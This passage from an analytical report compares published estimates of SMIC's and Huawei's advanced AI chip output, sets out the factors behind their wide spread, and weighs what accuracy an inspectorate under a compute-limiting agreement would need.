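| SemiAnalysis, April 2025 | 2025 | Nearly 50,000 wafers a month | Not stated | Nearly 50,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | End of 2025; 2026 | 45,000; 60,000 wafers a month | "Conservative" forecast | 45,000; 60,000 |
| Reuters, from Nikkei, February 2026 | Early 2026 | Under 20,000 wafers, all of China | Unnamed sources | Under 20,000 |
| American Enterprise Institute, April 2026 | Ceiling | Several million wafers | Imported scanners | 170,000–500,000 |

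Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four for 2025 and at least two for 2026. The highest estimate of advanced capacity, excluding the scanner ceiling, is three times the lowest, even though the lowest covers more companies. Three sources give about 800,000 chips for 2025, but they probably relied on some of the same reporting.

### What drives the spread

The number of working AI dies SMIC makes in a year is:

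dies = wafers a month × 12 × share for AI × candidates per wafer × yield

The share of wafers used for AI dies is the least certain of these. Patel and colleagues wrote that a share as low as single digits would be enough for more than a million dies a year, while their own baseline runs up to 20,000 of 45,000 wafers a month, or 44 percent. The range from 5 to 44 percent is ninefold, compared with a factor of about three for capacity and about two for yield. At 45,000 wafers a month, 80 candidate dies per wafer and a 30 percent yield, each percentage point of share adds about 130,000 dies a year.

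SMIC publishes nothing that would narrow estimates of the share of its advanced output that goes to AI chips. Patel and colleagues thought the share was low in 2025, because phone processors, with their smaller dies, were more profitable. But it could rise within months if the government wanted more AI chips. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe many chip designers now competing for the same production lines.

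For 2024 and 2025, the foreign stockpile matters even more than the share. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped chips containing about two million dies in those two years, which would have required about 2.6 million dies after allowing for packaging losses. They believe TSMC made 2.9 million dies for Huawei through Sophgo, so Huawei could have shipped all those chips without using any dies from SMIC. Yet they also expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, with many of the dies going into storage for lack of memory. Counting finished chips therefore cannot show whether SMIC made that many dies or none.

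Not knowing which chip design SMIC is making adds another source of error. For the Ascend 950, Huawei replaced the two 665-square-millimetre dies of the 910C with two of about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, this would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent and the number of chips per wafer from seven to about 25. An analyst who knew SMIC's exact wafer count but not which design was on the wafers could therefore be wrong about the number of chips by a factor of more than three. The 950 is also less powerful than its model number suggests.

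Patel and colleagues wrote that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". They probably meant per year, because 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of that size, including defective ones.

### Estimates that later evidence changed

Kessler's estimate differs most clearly from later work. According to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, he put Huawei's 2025 production capacity for advanced AI chips "at or below 200,000". Three months later, Patel and colleagues called that figure "significantly off the mark", and by 2026 the usual estimate was four times as high. The Commerce Department does not seem to have issued a correction.

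Kessler may have been estimating SMIC's output rather than Huawei's total. Fedasiuk and Torres write that most of the 800,000 chips came from wafers TSMC had made. If three quarters did, the remainder would be 200,000, and Kessler would have been right about SMIC and wrong about Huawei. Press reports of his testimony do not settle which he meant. An agreement would need to define which chips it counts before anyone could say whether a declaration was false.

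Officials soon had a very different number. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China cited a Bloomberg report that the White House had considered estimates of "a few million" 910Cs for 2026 when it decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The committee, which opposed the sale, replied that it was "far from clear" China could make the chip at scale. It argued that Huawei's flagship had relied on parts from Taiwan and South Korea, and that the next model, which SMIC would make, was a step backward. Each side's estimate supported its policy, which is a good reason not to leave such figures to governments with a stake in them.

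Patel and colleagues' own forecast for 2026 was too low. They expected Chinese HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs and thought Huawei could not make even a million Ascends without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips that would use Chinese HBM is similar, at 240,000, but its total is 1.5 million because Huawei designed a version that uses ordinary memory and the foreign stockpile lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. They had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Inspectors who monitored one scarce component could make the same mistake if a country redesigned its chips to avoid that component.

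Revisions to the other figures were smaller. Later estimates of Huawei's TSMC stockpile are up to 45 percent higher than the estimate from CSIS's sources. SemiAnalysis lowered its figure for SMIC's 2025 capacity by about 10 percent between April and September that year.

### How much error could an inspectorate accept?

Whether the estimates are accurate enough depends on what the agreement limits. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's own output. If Huawei's true figure were twice the estimate, the two companies' combined total would rise by less than 4 percent. An agreement meant only to keep a rough balance between countries could still work with an error that large.

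An agreement like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft could not rely on outside estimates, because a twofold error would be 55,000 times the draft's limit of 16 H100s for undeclared clusters. The wafer balance needed records accurate to about 170 wafers to catch 300 hidden wafers a month, but outside estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than 25,000 wafers.

A monthly count of the wafers SMIC starts on each mask set in its advanced fabs would narrow the range of estimates most. It would establish both capacity and the share used for AI dies, and a register of designs would give the die size. Yield would remain uncertain by a factor of about two, and inspectors would have to count dies from abroad in Huawei's warehouses. SMIC's yield figures alone would help much less, because the ninefold uncertainty about the share would remain. Without admitting inspectors,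 SMIC could resume publishing its revenue by process, which would narrow the estimates of capacity but not of AI chip output.

Inspectors could not simply accept SMIC's count, so they would need the sealed counters on scanners, or an equivalent, in the fabs of more than one company. Patel and colleagues cite reporting that a group of new fabs, which they believe Huawei owns and runs, could together make more than SMIC in 2026. If so, even a perfect count at SMIC would miss more than half of China's advanced wafers.
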